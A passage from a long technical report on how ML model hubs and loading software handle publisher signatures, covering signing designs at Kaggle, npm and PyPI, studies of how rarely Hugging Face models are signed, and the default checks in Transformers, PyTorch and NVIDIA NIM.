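Kaggle's design is a compromise between the two. Each signature names the uploader, but Kaggle supplies the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled Kaggle's login system could obtain a certificate in any user's name. The intruder would leave an entry in Sigstore's transparency log, which would not happen at a hub that signs with its own private key and keeps no public record. The real publisher could discover the forgery only by watching the log.

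The next table shows which attacks a user could detect by checking the signature, if they know which signer to expect and reject unsigned models.

| Attack | Publisher signs with a key or login outside the hub | Hub signs with its own key | Hub vouches for the uploader, as in Kaggle's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the model on a mirror site | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder alters files in the hub's storage | Detected | Detected, unless the intruder can also use the signing key | Detected, unless the intruder also controls the login system |
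| An intruder controls the whole hub | Detected | Not detected | Not detected by the check, but the log has a record |
| A thief uploads through the publisher's hub account | Detected | Not detected | Not detected by the check, but the log has a record |

A publisher's signature doesn't protect users if an attacker gets into the system that makes it. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, and released malicious versions on PyPI. Nesbitt recounts that the first versions came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a leaked token, had none, so investigators could tell the two batches apart. If PyPI had instead signed every upload with its own key, both batches would have carried the same kind of signature.

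A hub can use more than one approach. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, stores two signed statements for each version that a developer publishes with provenance, a record of where and how the package was built. The statement about the build is backed by a Sigstore certificate, and the registry signs the other with its own key to confirm publication. ralphbean's naming proposal describes a similar arrangement for models, with the publisher's model.sig next to a second file called model.huggingface.sig.

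However, adding a second file could make the OpenSSF tool reject the model unless the user excluded that file from the check. The proposal's preferred design is therefore a single file to which each party appends its signature. The hub would also have to decide which uploaded files its own signature should cover.

If a hub signs models itself, its pages should show who signed each one. With a plain "signed" badge, a model uploaded from a stolen account could look the same as one its developer signed independently.

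Hugging Face's most promising approach is probably to automate signing by publishers, as PyPI has done. A GitHub workflow could sign the model through Sigstore just before uploading it, using an identity that Hugging Face doesn't control. A stolen Hugging Face account would then not be enough to forge the signature, and the publisher would have no key to manage. Hugging Face has accepted uploads from such workflows since June 2026, but its announcement did not mention signing the models.

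## How many downloaded models are signed?

Probably very few downloaded models are signed, although nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on any hub. The two existing measurements cover Hugging Face, predate OMS, and count signed commits rather than signed releases.

### Repositories with signed commits in 2022

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues tried to copy every model repository on Hugging Face on August 15 and 16, 2022. About 0.3% of the copies failed, which left the team with the full histories of 63,182 repositories.

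They found signed commits in 132 of these, or 0.21%. They did not report how many of the signatures were valid or what share of each repository's commits were signed. A repository with a single signed spelling correction would presumably count the same as one whose publisher signed every commit.

Signing was also rare among publishers who had proved their identity in another way. Hugging Face marks an organization as verified once it shows that it controls a web domain. Of 6,243 organizations, 199 were verified, and only two of those had a repository with signed commits.

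### Signed commits in 2023

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study involving two of the same researchers, compared Hugging Face with three software registries. The researchers started with 559,517 models and excluded 5,138 gated ones, which users can download only after a step such as agreeing to terms of use. To follow changes over time, they kept only models with at least five commits between 2015 and the end of 2023. This left 128,338 repositories, about 23% of the total.

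The researchers then copied each repository and looked for signed commits. Hugging Face declined to give them its users' public keys, so they couldn't check the signatures themselves and relied on the website's "Verified" and "Unverified" labels.

About 100,000 of the repositories received a total of 2.02 million commits in 2023. About 1,240 of those commits were signed, or 0.06%, which the paper rounds to 0.1%. Only 296 of the signatures passed Hugging Face's check, or about one for every 6,800 commits. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of that year's files were signed.

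A publisher who signed correctly but never uploaded their public key would also get the "Unverified" label, so the 944 or so signatures that failed are not evidence of tampering. Without the keys, Schorlemmer and colleagues could not tell how many failed for this reason.

The 0.21% figure is a share of repositories and the 0.06% figure is a share of commits, so the difference between them doesn't mean that signing declined. The repositories in the later study had about 20 commits each in 2023, so one signed commit in a typical repository would be 5% of its commits. At most about 0.3% of the repositories with commits that year had a valid signature, even if all 296 valid signatures were in different repositories.

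### What the two studies leave out

Neither method would detect an OMS signature. If IBM uploaded model.sig in an unsigned commit, both studies would treat the Granite repository as unsigned.

The later study also excluded roughly 426,000 models because they had fewer than five commits. This could bias the result in either direction. Hobbyists who upload one model and never return probably don't sign it, but a company with a careful release process might also upload a finished model in one or two commits. Gated models made up 0.9% of the total, but some may be popular.

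Hugging Face now seems to sign some commits itself, which would also complicate any attempt to repeat these studies. The user AmitMY uploaded a model file with the hub's Python library, and the resulting commit has the "verified" label. Hugging Face probably created and signed that commit on the user's behalf, although its guide to signed commits doesn't mention the practice. If it had done this throughout 2023, Schorlemmer and colleagues would surely have found far more than 1,240 signed commits, so the practice probably became common later.

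Such signatures can greatly distort a count. GitHub, for example, signs the edits that people make on its website, whether or not they have ever created a key. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59% of nearly 5.9 billion commits from public software projects, but only 0.74% of commit authors had signed with a personal key. About half of all commit authors had signed commits only because a platform had signed for them.

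A new count of signed commits on Hugging Face could therefore show a huge increase even if no publisher had changed their habits.

### Is there a newer count?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a count of OMS files on hubs or of model signatures in Sigstore's transparency log. The most recent measurement seems to be for 2023, more than a year before the OMS tool's first stable release.

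Researchers could count model.sig files on Hugging Face in much the same way as they have counted other files. In one part of *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 93.4% of the 6,664 models had no LICENSE file. Large studies of the site are also feasible. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected descriptive data on 1.86 million models to trace which ones derive from which.

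Inventories of model components are another place to look for signatures. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated an inventory for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models. They used an existing tool that scores inventories on five groups of fields, such as those for the license, training data and documentation links. None of the groups is specifically for signatures, so a high score doesn't mean a model is signed.

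### How to count signed models

A count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face would not require anyone to download the weights. It could work like this:

1. **Fix the list of models.** Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized copies in one format and published the exact list with a script that repeats their audit. A signature count could do the same for the most popular models of every kind. It could also cover every model with more than 100 downloads, as Erfan and colleagues did.
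2. **Look for signature files.** Hugging Face provides a list of each repository's files and their sizes, which *Learning From the Best* (2026) used to calculate the size of models. The counter would look for model.sig and for other likely names, since NVIDIA's signatures arrive as result.sigstore. They would also have to open each file to make sure that it was an OMS signature.
3. **Check the signatures.** Verification normally requires the downloaded files, but Hugging Face already lists a SHA-256 digest for each large file. If the publisher used the same hash function on whole files, that value should match the one in the manifest. This relies on Hugging Face to report the digests honestly, which is reasonable for a survey but not for a security check.
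4. **Identify the signers.** If a publisher hasn't stated which signer identity to expect, the count should list the signature separately.

The transparency log would be a poorer source. It would omit NVIDIA's models, which the company signs with its own certificate, and include tests and models that the signer never released. The log also covers all kinds of software, so anyone counting would have to pick out the models. They could search for a known signer, such as IBM's Granite address, but this would count each signing event, so a model signed three times would appear three times.

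### Counting models or counting downloads

A signing rate can weight models equally or by downloads. The download-weighted rate is the downloads of signed models divided by the downloads of all models.

The two can be very different. In this invented example, a hub has four models with 10,000 downloads between them:

| Model | Downloads | If only A is signed | If all but A are signed |
|---|---|---|---|
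| A | 9,000 | signed | unsigned |
| B | 700 | unsigned | signed |
| C | 200 | unsigned | signed |
| D | 100 | unsigned | signed |
| **Rate by model** | | 25% | 75% |
| **Rate by download** | | 90% | 10% |

The share of models that are signed is the better measure of publishers' habits, but measuring how often a download comes with a signature requires weighting each model by its number of downloads.

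Downloads on Hugging Face are even more unequal than in the example. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, or 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads. By August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) attributes that figure to Hugging Face's mid-year report.

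If publishers signed only that 1.5%, about 44,000 repositories, signed models would make up 1.5% of all models but 99.2% of downloads. If they signed only the rest, the shares would be 98.5% and 0.8%.

The spring review put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, while theCUBE Research puts it at 85.6%. The hub grew by only about a fifth between January and August, too little to explain the difference, so the two sources probably used different methods. Either way, most models hardly affect the weighted rate.

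Neither of the two older studies weighted its results by downloads. If one of the 132 repositories with signed commits in 2022 was extremely popular, the weighted rate could have been well above 0.21%. The studies show that few publishers signed, but not how many downloads came from repositories with signed commits.

### Whose signatures would matter most?

A single publisher could noticeably raise the weighted rate by signing one model. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* lists all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the most popular model on July 9, 2026. This small model converts sentences into lists of numbers so software can compare their meanings. It had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most-downloaded models. Signing it would raise the weighted rate within that group by up to 9.1 percentage points, but the rate by model by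 only 0.03 points. The top ten models had 24.8% of the group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4%.

Among companies, Alibaba would probably make the largest difference by signing its Qwen models. According to MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a company blog post and so a weaker source, Qwen accounts for 18.5% of the downloads of the top 1,000 models, the top five organizations for 46.1%, and the top ten for 58.5%.

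Qwen's lead is larger among language models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, against 71.2 million for the next eight major organizations combined. Six Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as six competing organizations combined. If Alibaba had signed those six models, it would have affected about as many downloads that month as if all six competitors had signed everything they had released.

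But to raise the weighted rate quickly, publishers would have to sign small, older models as well as new releases. The AI Wire reports that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads.

The ranking also depends on how one counts downloads. The count Liu and Tsai used covers only the previous 30 days, so it favors models in current use over those that were popular years ago. Automated systems can also download the same model repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) includes figures that count each user only once per model. AI World points out that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 rank much higher on that measure, as does LM Studio Community, whose models users need to download only once to run in the LM Studio program.

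Counting users is probably better for estimating how many people could check a signature. But a server that fetches a model each time it starts could also verify it each time, so counting every download is better for estimating how much automated checking would be possible.

### How often do users verify?

No public figure appears to exist for how often users verify model signatures. The nearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who interviewed 12 people who had published models on Hugging Face about how they chose models to reuse. They summarized the answers as a four-stage process in which the user decides whether to reuse a model, selects one, tests it and deploys it. Their description of these stages doesn't include checking a signature.

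Most of the interviewees treated a model's popularity as a sign that other people trusted it. Only three of the 12 mentioned security or privacy risks as a challenge. This suggests that verification was not a prominent concern, but it is weak evidence about current habits because the sample was small, the interviews took place before OMS existed, and few Hugging Face models had a signature of any kind to check.

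Download statistics can't answer this question. Friedman explains that a "download" is a request for certain of a model's files, and the request may ask only for information about a file. Users verify signatures later, on their machines, and the hub doesn't learn whether they ran the check or what the result was. Jiang and colleagues likewise couldn't measure how often users pinned a revision by requesting a specific commit, though they could measure most of Hugging Face's other protections. Sigstore's log records when someone signs a model, but not when someone checks the signature.

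Hugging Face could count requests for model.sig, but the count would be misleading because anyone who downloads the whole Granite folder also gets the signature, even if they have never heard of model signing.

NVIDIA can better estimate how often users verify models, because they download the signature with a separate command. Few people would do that unless they intended to check it. NVIDIA could compare signature downloads with model downloads for each signed version. The ratio would be only a rough guide, since a company might download a signature once and use it to check hundreds of copies, or download it and never run the check.

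## Why do so few publishers sign?

In ordinary software registries, most publishers sign only when the registry requires it or when their upload software does it for them. The same is probably true of models, but there is less evidence, because the main study could test very little on Hugging Face.

### Comparing four registries

Schorlemmer and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment to find out what makes publishers sign. They compared groups of publishers that already worked under different registry rules, because researchers cannot assign publishers to registries at random.

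The four registries studied had different signing policies. Maven Central has required signatures on Java packages since 2005. PyPI allowed signatures, but stopped encouraging them on its website in March 2018 and dropped the feature in May 2023. Docker Hub, which distributes container images, had an optional built-in signing tool. Hugging Face let publishers sign commits but neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

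The comparison assumes that publishers on all four sites would behave alike under the same rules and with the same tools. If Java developers were more careful than people who train models, the researchers would wrongly credit the difference to Maven Central's policy.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed in 2023 | Share of those signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
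| Docker Hub | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The differences among the three low rates don't mean much, because a commit is often a much smaller piece of work than a container image, and PyPI's figure includes seven months after PyPI dropped signatures. But these details can't explain the gap between Maven Central and the rest.

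### What changed how many publishers signed

A newer measurement suggests that publishers who sign because a registry rejects unsigned files would hardly sign at all if they had the choice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages that release regularly. On Maven Central, 99% of the packages had the required signature, which uses an older system called PGP. Only 0.1% of releases had a Sigstore signature, which Maven Central accepts but does not require.

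Both figures describe the same publishers on the same site, so differences between Java developers and other developers can't explain the gap. However, publishers who have already signed once have less reason to add a second signature, so 0.1% may understate how many would sign if no signature were required.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also compared daily signing rates before and after particular events, allowing six months for an effect to appear. Signing on PyPI fell after the 2018 change to its website. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a September 2019 update that made image tags and security scans more visible, while neither PyPI nor Maven Central changed significantly at that time.

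These tests are weaker evidence than the comparison between registries. PyPI's signing rate fell throughout the period, so the average after almost any date would probably have been lower than the average before it. Docker Hub also showed a small but statistically significant change after PyPI altered its website, though PyPI's alteration is very unlikely to have caused it. The method therefore seems to pick up some ordinary drift as well as real effects.

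### Did major attacks lead people to sign?

The researchers found no discernible effect on signing from major attacks, government guidance or new industry standards. The attacks included SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020, in which intruders spread malicious code through a company's software updates, and the April 2019 break-in at Docker Hub, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts.

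After the SolarWinds attack, the tests for Maven Central and Docker Hub each gave a p-value of 0.021, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. Neither result was significant at the study's 1% threshold, but both would have been at the more common 5% threshold, so "no discernible effect" is slightly too strong. The effects were small in any case, and there is no sign that an attack ever turned a registry where few people sign into one where most do.

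Attacks may still affect signing indirectly by changing what registries do. npm added trusted publishing in July 2025 and at first planned to let its use grow gradually. After a series of attacks, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) urged projects to adopt it as soon as possible. A study that looks for a rise in signing within six months of an attack could easily miss this kind of effect, because the registry has to change its plans first.

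### Better tools made better signatures, but not more of them

Docker Hub's signing tool, Docker Content Trust, checked each signature when creating it. Schorlemmer and colleagues found only valid signatures there, partly because they could see only whether a signature existed and counted every existing one as valid.

On Maven Central, by contrast, more than a quarter of the signatures from 2023 failed, nearly all because of a problem with the public key, most often that it had expired. The researchers counted a key as expired if it had expired by the time they checked, so some of these signatures were valid when the publisher made them. But 16.8% of the files with expired keys had been signed after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

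A requirement therefore produces signatures, but users may not be able to check them. Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that a registry with both a requirement and a dedicated tool, a combination none of the four had, would get many high-quality signatures.

Docker Content Trust shows that even a good signing tool can get little use when it is optional. Docker says that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub rely on the service, and plans to shut it down completely on December 8, 2026. Publishers who used it will have to sign again with a different tool, because Docker can't make replacement signatures for them.

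### The first signature

A package that had been signed once was far more likely to be signed again. On Docker Hub, 2.5% of all tags had a signature, compared with 88.3% of tags that came after a signed one in the same project. The corresponding figures were 1.25% and 42.6% on PyPI, and 0.07% and 15.1% on Hugging Face.

Schorlemmer and colleagues take this as evidence that getting started is the hard part. A publisher who has created a key and added signing to a release script can sign later releases with little effort. But publishers who care about security are more likely both to sign once and to keep signing, so persuading a reluctant publisher to sign one release might not lead them to sign more.

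### How far does this apply to models?

Schorlemmer and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their before-and-after tests because it had too few signatures to analyze. It also hadn't changed its signing policy, so there was no policy change to test. The study therefore doesn't establish whether an attack on a model hub, or a new button on its website, would lead model publishers to sign.

The researchers also doubt that their main assumption holds for Hugging Face. Many models there come from research, where people have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. They suggest that signing commits may also be an odd thing to ask of people who want to release a model.

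The finding about signing requirements should carry over to model hubs most easily, because it hardly depends on who the publishers are. If Hugging Face rejected unsigned models, nearly all new models would have signatures. The study doesn't show how many publishers would leave for another hub. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that the requirement doesn't seem to have made Maven Central less popular, but it has been in place there for two decades, and Maven Central serves professional programmers. A hub with millions of repositories, many of them experiments that hardly anyone downloads, would be taking a bigger risk.

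The finding about repeat signing is harder to apply. After a first signature, about 85% of later commits on Hugging Face were still unsigned, perhaps because several people often work on one repository and each needs a key. OMS avoids this problem because one person or program signs the whole release. But the study measured repeat signing within a single package, and model publishers often put each new model in a new repository. There seems to be no data on whether a company that signs one model goes on to sign the next.

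### What practitioners find difficult

Interviews can show what publishers find difficult about signing, which signature counts can't. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews of about 50 minutes each with 18 security practitioners from 13 organizations. The researchers started with members of the organizing committee for KubeCon, a conference on cloud software, and found the others through recommendations and their own contacts.

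All 18 interviewees said that their organizations sign their final products, so the interviews are not direct evidence of why other publishers don't. They do show what people who are unusually good at signing find difficult about it. The most common difficulty, named by ten interviewees, was key management, which includes keeping the private key safe and getting the public key to users. Six described trouble fitting signing tools into their existing systems, and five a lack of expertise. One organization needed a substantial engineering project to sign the hundreds of container images it had to sign each day.

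Kalu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether security failures drive signing. In their results, interviewees recalled a range of failures, including four attacks, and only one failure, a vulnerability rather than an attack, led to a change in signing. Yet in the discussion, the researchers write that major failures drive signing in industry, unlike in open source. The results are better evidence because they include counts.

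### Did keyless signing remove the difficulties?

Keyless signing should help with the most common complaint, key management. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, by Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, examines how practitioners experience keyless signing in Sigstore, based on 17 interviews held between November 2023 and February 2024. These appear to be the same interviews as in the 2025 study, with one left out, since the participant lists match, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

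Thirteen of the 17 interviewees worked at organizations that used Sigstore. Eight praised how easy it was, and several were glad that they no longer had to distribute keys. Six said that their teams had used no signing tool before Sigstore, which suggests that an easier tool can bring in new signers. However, some had helped to build Sigstore or worked with people who had, so they were not typical newcomers.

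Keyless signing also brought new difficulties. Six interviewees had problems with the transparency log, six with speed or limits on how many signatures the public service would make, and six with the documentation. Some needed to work on isolated networks, where they couldn't reach the log. Others wanted to run a private Sigstore installation and found little guidance.

Most of these problems would trouble a model publisher less than a large software company. A lab that releases a few models a month won't run into a limit on signatures, for example. But poor documentation and privacy concerns would affect both.

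The interviews took place more than a year before the first stable release of the OMS tool, and no interviewee described how to sign a model. The researchers tried to check their findings with a survey of Sigstore users, but received only seven usable responses after five months of requests.

### What a publisher pays and what it gets

The first reason is that signing takes work. Someone has to choose a tool, add it to the release process, decide whose identity will sign, and tell users which identity to expect. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues for signing but also notes its tooling and operating costs.

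The benefit of signing comes later, if at all, because a signed model works exactly like an unsigned one until some part of the infrastructure is compromised. Nesbitt describes tools of this kind as designed for that situation.

A signature protects only the users who check it, so a publisher does all the work of signing but can't ensure most of the benefit. One interviewee's company had signed its container images from the start and had tried to interest customers in the signatures, but knew of no customer who verified them. Two other interviewees said that managers gave them little reason to spend time on signing.

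Signatures can help investigators even when no user checks them, as the attestations did in the Ultralytics case. But that benefit is hard to show to a manager before something goes wrong.

Keyless signing also reduces privacy. Signing with a personal account permanently records that login identity, often an email address, in the public log. Companies worry about what else the log might reveal. Of the six interviewees who had concerns about the log, five mentioned privacy. A lab that followed CoSAI's advice to sign right after training could leave a public trace of its activity before it had announced a model.

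Publishers can limit what signing exposes. IBM signs its Granite models with an email address created for signing instead of an employee's. A publisher who signs from an automated GitHub workflow exposes the names of the repository and workflow, but no email address. A company can also use an ordinary key or certificate, as NVIDIA does, but then it has to protect the key.

Signing can also commit a publisher to keep signing. pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, has an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro tried this setting on the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 failed to install. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix that the maintainers of one package had published by hand, without the evidence its other releases had. If model loaders adopted a similar rule, a lab that signed one release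 and forgot to sign the next could prevent its users from loading the new one, a risk it would avoid by never signing.

Some publishers have strong reasons to sign. One interviewee worked at a company where a senior executive could be sued personally for misstating what was in its software. Another said their company signed largely because operating systems and other platforms would otherwise block its products. Publishers whose models get copied to mirrors and isolated networks also gain more from signing, because a hub's own security can't protect those copies. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face has none of these reasons.

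### Would automatic signing make motivation irrelevant?

If software signed every upload automatically, signing wouldn't depend on whether publishers cared about it. PyPI's designers had this in mind for attestations, and Trail of Bits, which did much of the development, describes enabling them by default as a key design constraint. Kaggle tried something similar for models.

Defaults can have a large effect on signing. Between 2015 and 2023, when publishers had to make PGP signatures themselves, 1.2% of files on PyPI had one. In 2025, the first full year of attestations, 17% of uploads had an attestation, according to PyPI (2025). That share is roughly fourteen times as high, and nothing suggests that Python developers' interest in security grew by as much.

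On PyPI, 83% of uploads still had no attestations. PyPI at first offered automatic attestations only to projects that used trusted publishing from GitHub with PyPI's own upload tool (PyPI, 2024). It has since extended support to its other trusted publishing providers, but someone who uploads from a laptop still doesn't get an attestation. In 2025, only a little over 20% of files came through trusted publishing. Most of those files therefore did get attestations, and the remaining task was to persuade everyone else to change how they publish.

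Santos-Grueiro's figures for 2026 show how much depends on what the publisher has to do:

| Evidence | What the publisher has to do | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| npm's own signature | Nothing | 100% of packages |
| PGP signature on Maven Central | Sign, because the registry requires it | 99% of packages |
| npm attestation | Release from a supported automated workflow | 43% of packages |
| PyPI attestation | Release from a supported automated workflow | 40% of packages |
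| RubyGems attestation | Mostly opt in; automatic in some cases since 2026 | 5.9% of releases |
| Sigstore signature on Maven Central | Opt in | 0.1% of releases |

The middle rows make automation look more successful than it is across a whole registry. The samples contain only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and favor frequent publishers, which are more likely to have automated their releases. A package also counts if any one of its releases had an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Rust's crates.io, and found evidence of this kind for only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry.

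Publishers' motivation stops mattering only when automatic signing covers every way of uploading. npm achieves this by signing releases itself, but a registry's own signature gives weaker protection. Stronger protection requires publishers to sign with an identity the registry doesn't control, and many won't set one up unless they must.

If Hugging Face made signing a default part of trusted publishing, the increase in signed models would depend on how many publishers release models from automated workflows. Nothing would change for people who upload by hand or straight from the machine that trained the model. Popular older models would also remain unsigned until their publishers signed the existing files.

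## Do loading libraries check signatures?

Loading libraries don't seem to check model signatures by default. The evidence is best for Hugging Face's download software and NVIDIA's NIM containers, neither of which automatically checks the publisher's signature on a model. They offer other checks instead, some that detect damaged files and others that block dangerous code.

### What happens when a program loads a model by name

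GPT-2 is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A Python program can load it by passing the name `openai-community/gpt2` to the `from_pretrained` function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Transformers then selects a version, downloads the files, stores them on disk and reads them into memory.

A model's name identifies a repository but not a version. In June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the company's download tool fetched the newest commit on the main branch unless the user asked for another. Transformers uses the same download functions, so the same line of code can load different weights from one month to the next. Users can prevent this by pinning a commit hash, but not by specifying a branch or tag, because the publisher can move those.

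Even when a user specifies a commit hash, they rely on the hub to send the files that belong to that commit, unless the software recomputes the files' digests. To check a signature, Transformers would also need the expected signer's identity. The model name doesn't include that identity, so the user would have to supply it, or the library would need a trusted list of publishers and their signer identities.

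The next step is to fetch the files. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2's repository has 26 files. Eleven, totaling 5.6 GB, hold the model in different formats for different software. Transformers needs only one of these, such as the 548 MB safetensors file, plus a few small files for the settings and tokenizer.

If OpenAI had signed the whole folder, the standard OMS check would fail on this partial download because most of the signed files would be missing. A loader could still verify the files it needed by fetching model.sig, checking the signature on the manifest, and comparing digests for only those files. It would also have to refuse any file that the manifest didn't list.

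Transformers then caches the files on the user's disk, in a folder named after the commit, and can reuse them the next time. Users can check the cached files with a separate command, `hf cache verify`, which compares their checksums with those of the hub's files for that revision (Hugging Face, 2025). A checksum mismatch causes an error. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the command, missing or extra files cause only a warning by default, but users can turn those warnings into errors.

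Because the expected values come from the hub, this check can reveal a damaged or altered cache but not a compromised hub. As of June 2026, Hugging Face's list of main commands included no command for verifying a publisher's signature.

The entries in a downloaded model's cache folder are normally links to files elsewhere on the disk, and the OpenSSF tool accepts links only if the user adds `--allow_symlinks`. If the user downloads to an ordinary folder instead, Hugging Face's software adds a subfolder for its own records. The OpenSSF tool might reject an authentic model because the files in this subfolder are unsigned, unless the user excludes them.

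Finally, Transformers reads the weights into memory, and the danger at this point depends on the file format. PyTorch, the framework Transformers usually runs on, has traditionally stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can run code hidden in a file when it is opened. The safetensors format can't run code. PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode called `weights_only`, the default since version 2.6 in January 2025.

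Some models also need Python code from the publisher. Transformers runs that code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, as Nguyen, Le and Babar note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how applications load models.

These limits on code protect the user's computer no matter who published the model, but they can't detect altered weights in a valid safetensors file, which a signature check could.

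### The defaults compared

| Software, with date or version | Checksums | Revision | File format | Publisher's code | Model signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's download tool (guide of June 2026) | Full check on request | Newest commit unless pinned | Downloads any format | Downloads it but doesn't run it | No main command for checking |
| Transformers (as described in October 2026) | Relies on the download tool | Newest commit unless pinned | Insists on safetensors only if the user asks | Off unless the user allows it | No documented check |
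| PyTorch's `torch.load` (2.6 and later) | No expected digest to compare | Reads a local file | Restricted pickle mode | Not part of its job | Still only a possibility in July 2026 |
| NVIDIA NIM (2.0.5 and 2.0.6) | Automatic for models on its built-in list | Set by the built-in list | Depends on the model | Off unless the user allows it | Separate check that the user runs |

The table leaves out vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, three popular programs for running models, so they may have checks that it doesn't list. NIM runs many of its models with vLLM but handles the downloads itself, so NIM's checksum check doesn't show what vLLM does on its own.

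Hugging Face's Datasets library, which loads training data, has a setting for checking downloaded files in full, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the default setting skips the checksums to save time.

### What NIM checks automatically

NVIDIA is unusually well placed to verify signatures when a model loads, because it controls the catalog, the signatures and the NIM containers.

Each NIM container includes a list of the model files it may need, with their locations and checksums. NVIDIA also calls this list a manifest, but it is separate from the signed manifest in an OMS file. When the container starts, it downloads the files for the chosen configuration and compares them with the list. NVIDIA's *Model Download*, written for NIM 2.0.6, states that this comparison is on by default.

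NVIDIA signs the container image, which contains the expected checksums for the model files. A user who verifies the image's signature can therefore authenticate the model indirectly. If an attacker replaced only the weights, their checksums would no longer match.

The indirect protection depends on the user checking the image, and NIM's instructions for verifying models don't include that check. The protection also requires checksums from a strong hash function, but NVIDIA's download guide doesn't name the function.

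A company can copy NVIDIA's models to its own storage and set `NIM_REPOSITORY_OVERRIDE` to download them from there. NIM still compares them with its built-in checksums, so the company would discover if someone had altered its copy before the download.

But NIM does not verify checksums for a model that the user selects with `NIM_MODEL_PATH`. This setting is for models not on NVIDIA's built-in list, such as a company's own fine-tuned model or one from Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* for version 2.0.5, the container creates a new list of such a model's files when it starts. Because this list is made from the current files, it can't show whether someone changed them earlier.

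### Why NIM's signature check can miss the loaded files

NVIDIA's 2.0.2 instructions have the user check the signature on a separately downloaded copy of the model. The container loads its own copy from a cache, which is at `/opt/nim/.cache` by default.

Suppose an attacker alters a weights file in that cache after the container downloads it. The user follows NVIDIA's instructions and downloads a clean copy from the catalog. The tool reports success because that copy is authentic, but the altered file is still in the cache.

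NIM's checksum check might detect the change the next time NIM starts, but NVIDIA describes the check as applying to downloaded files and doesn't say whether NIM repeats it for files already in the cache.

The user could link the two checks more closely by comparing the checksums in the container with the digests in the signed OMS manifest. If both used the same hash function and the values matched, the signature would cover the files that the container expects. NVIDIA's instructions tell the user to open the container's list to find the catalog version, but they don't include this comparison.

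Verifying the copy that the container will use would be more direct. NIM's `create-model-store` command writes a cached model to an ordinary folder. An administrator could run the OpenSSF tool on that folder, make it read-only for the container, and tell NIM to load the model from there. NIM links to local files instead of copying them, so the server would read the same files the administrator checked.

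NVIDIA doesn't document this combination. It might need adjustment, because a NIM configuration may leave out signed files or add unsigned ones. NIM would skip its own checksum check for the local folder, but the signature check would already have compared every signed file with its digest. Anyone with write access to the folder could still change the model after the signature check.

### Have later versions of NIM changed this?

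NIM's automatic checks appear to have stayed much the same through the summer of 2026. The settings listed for version 2.0.5 include none for verifying a signature. NVIDIA's *CLI Reference* for version 2.0.8 lists eight actions that the container can perform, including starting the server, downloading a model and copying it to other storage, but none that verifies a signature.

NVIDIA's documentation for versions 2.0.8 (updated July 10, 2026) and 2.0.9 still had a separate page on signature verification. In August, the *Release Notes* for version 2.0.10 described new features, security fixes and bug fixes, but no automatic signature check.

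The highlights and new features in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 2.1.7, which was available by November 27, 2026, don't mention signature verification either. This is weaker evidence than the complete lists for the earlier versions, because NVIDIA could have added it in a release between 2.0.10 and 2.1.7.

The same release notes describe a further difficulty with some configurations of Google's Gemma 4 models. To run faster, these use a second, smaller model to predict several words ahead, and the main model checks its predictions. NVIDIA doesn't package the smaller model with these configurations, so NIM downloads it from Hugging Face every time the container starts.

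A signature on the NVIDIA package can't cover a model outside it, so a user who had verified the main model would still load the smaller one without checking who published it. Altering the smaller model should mostly affect speed, because the main model checks its predictions, but an unsafe file could still put the machine at risk. NIM can pin some of these smaller models to a specific revision. Users can also turn off speculative decoding with `NIM_SPECDEC_ENABLE=0` on the hardware where NVIDIA tested that workaround.

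### Do applications add their own checks?

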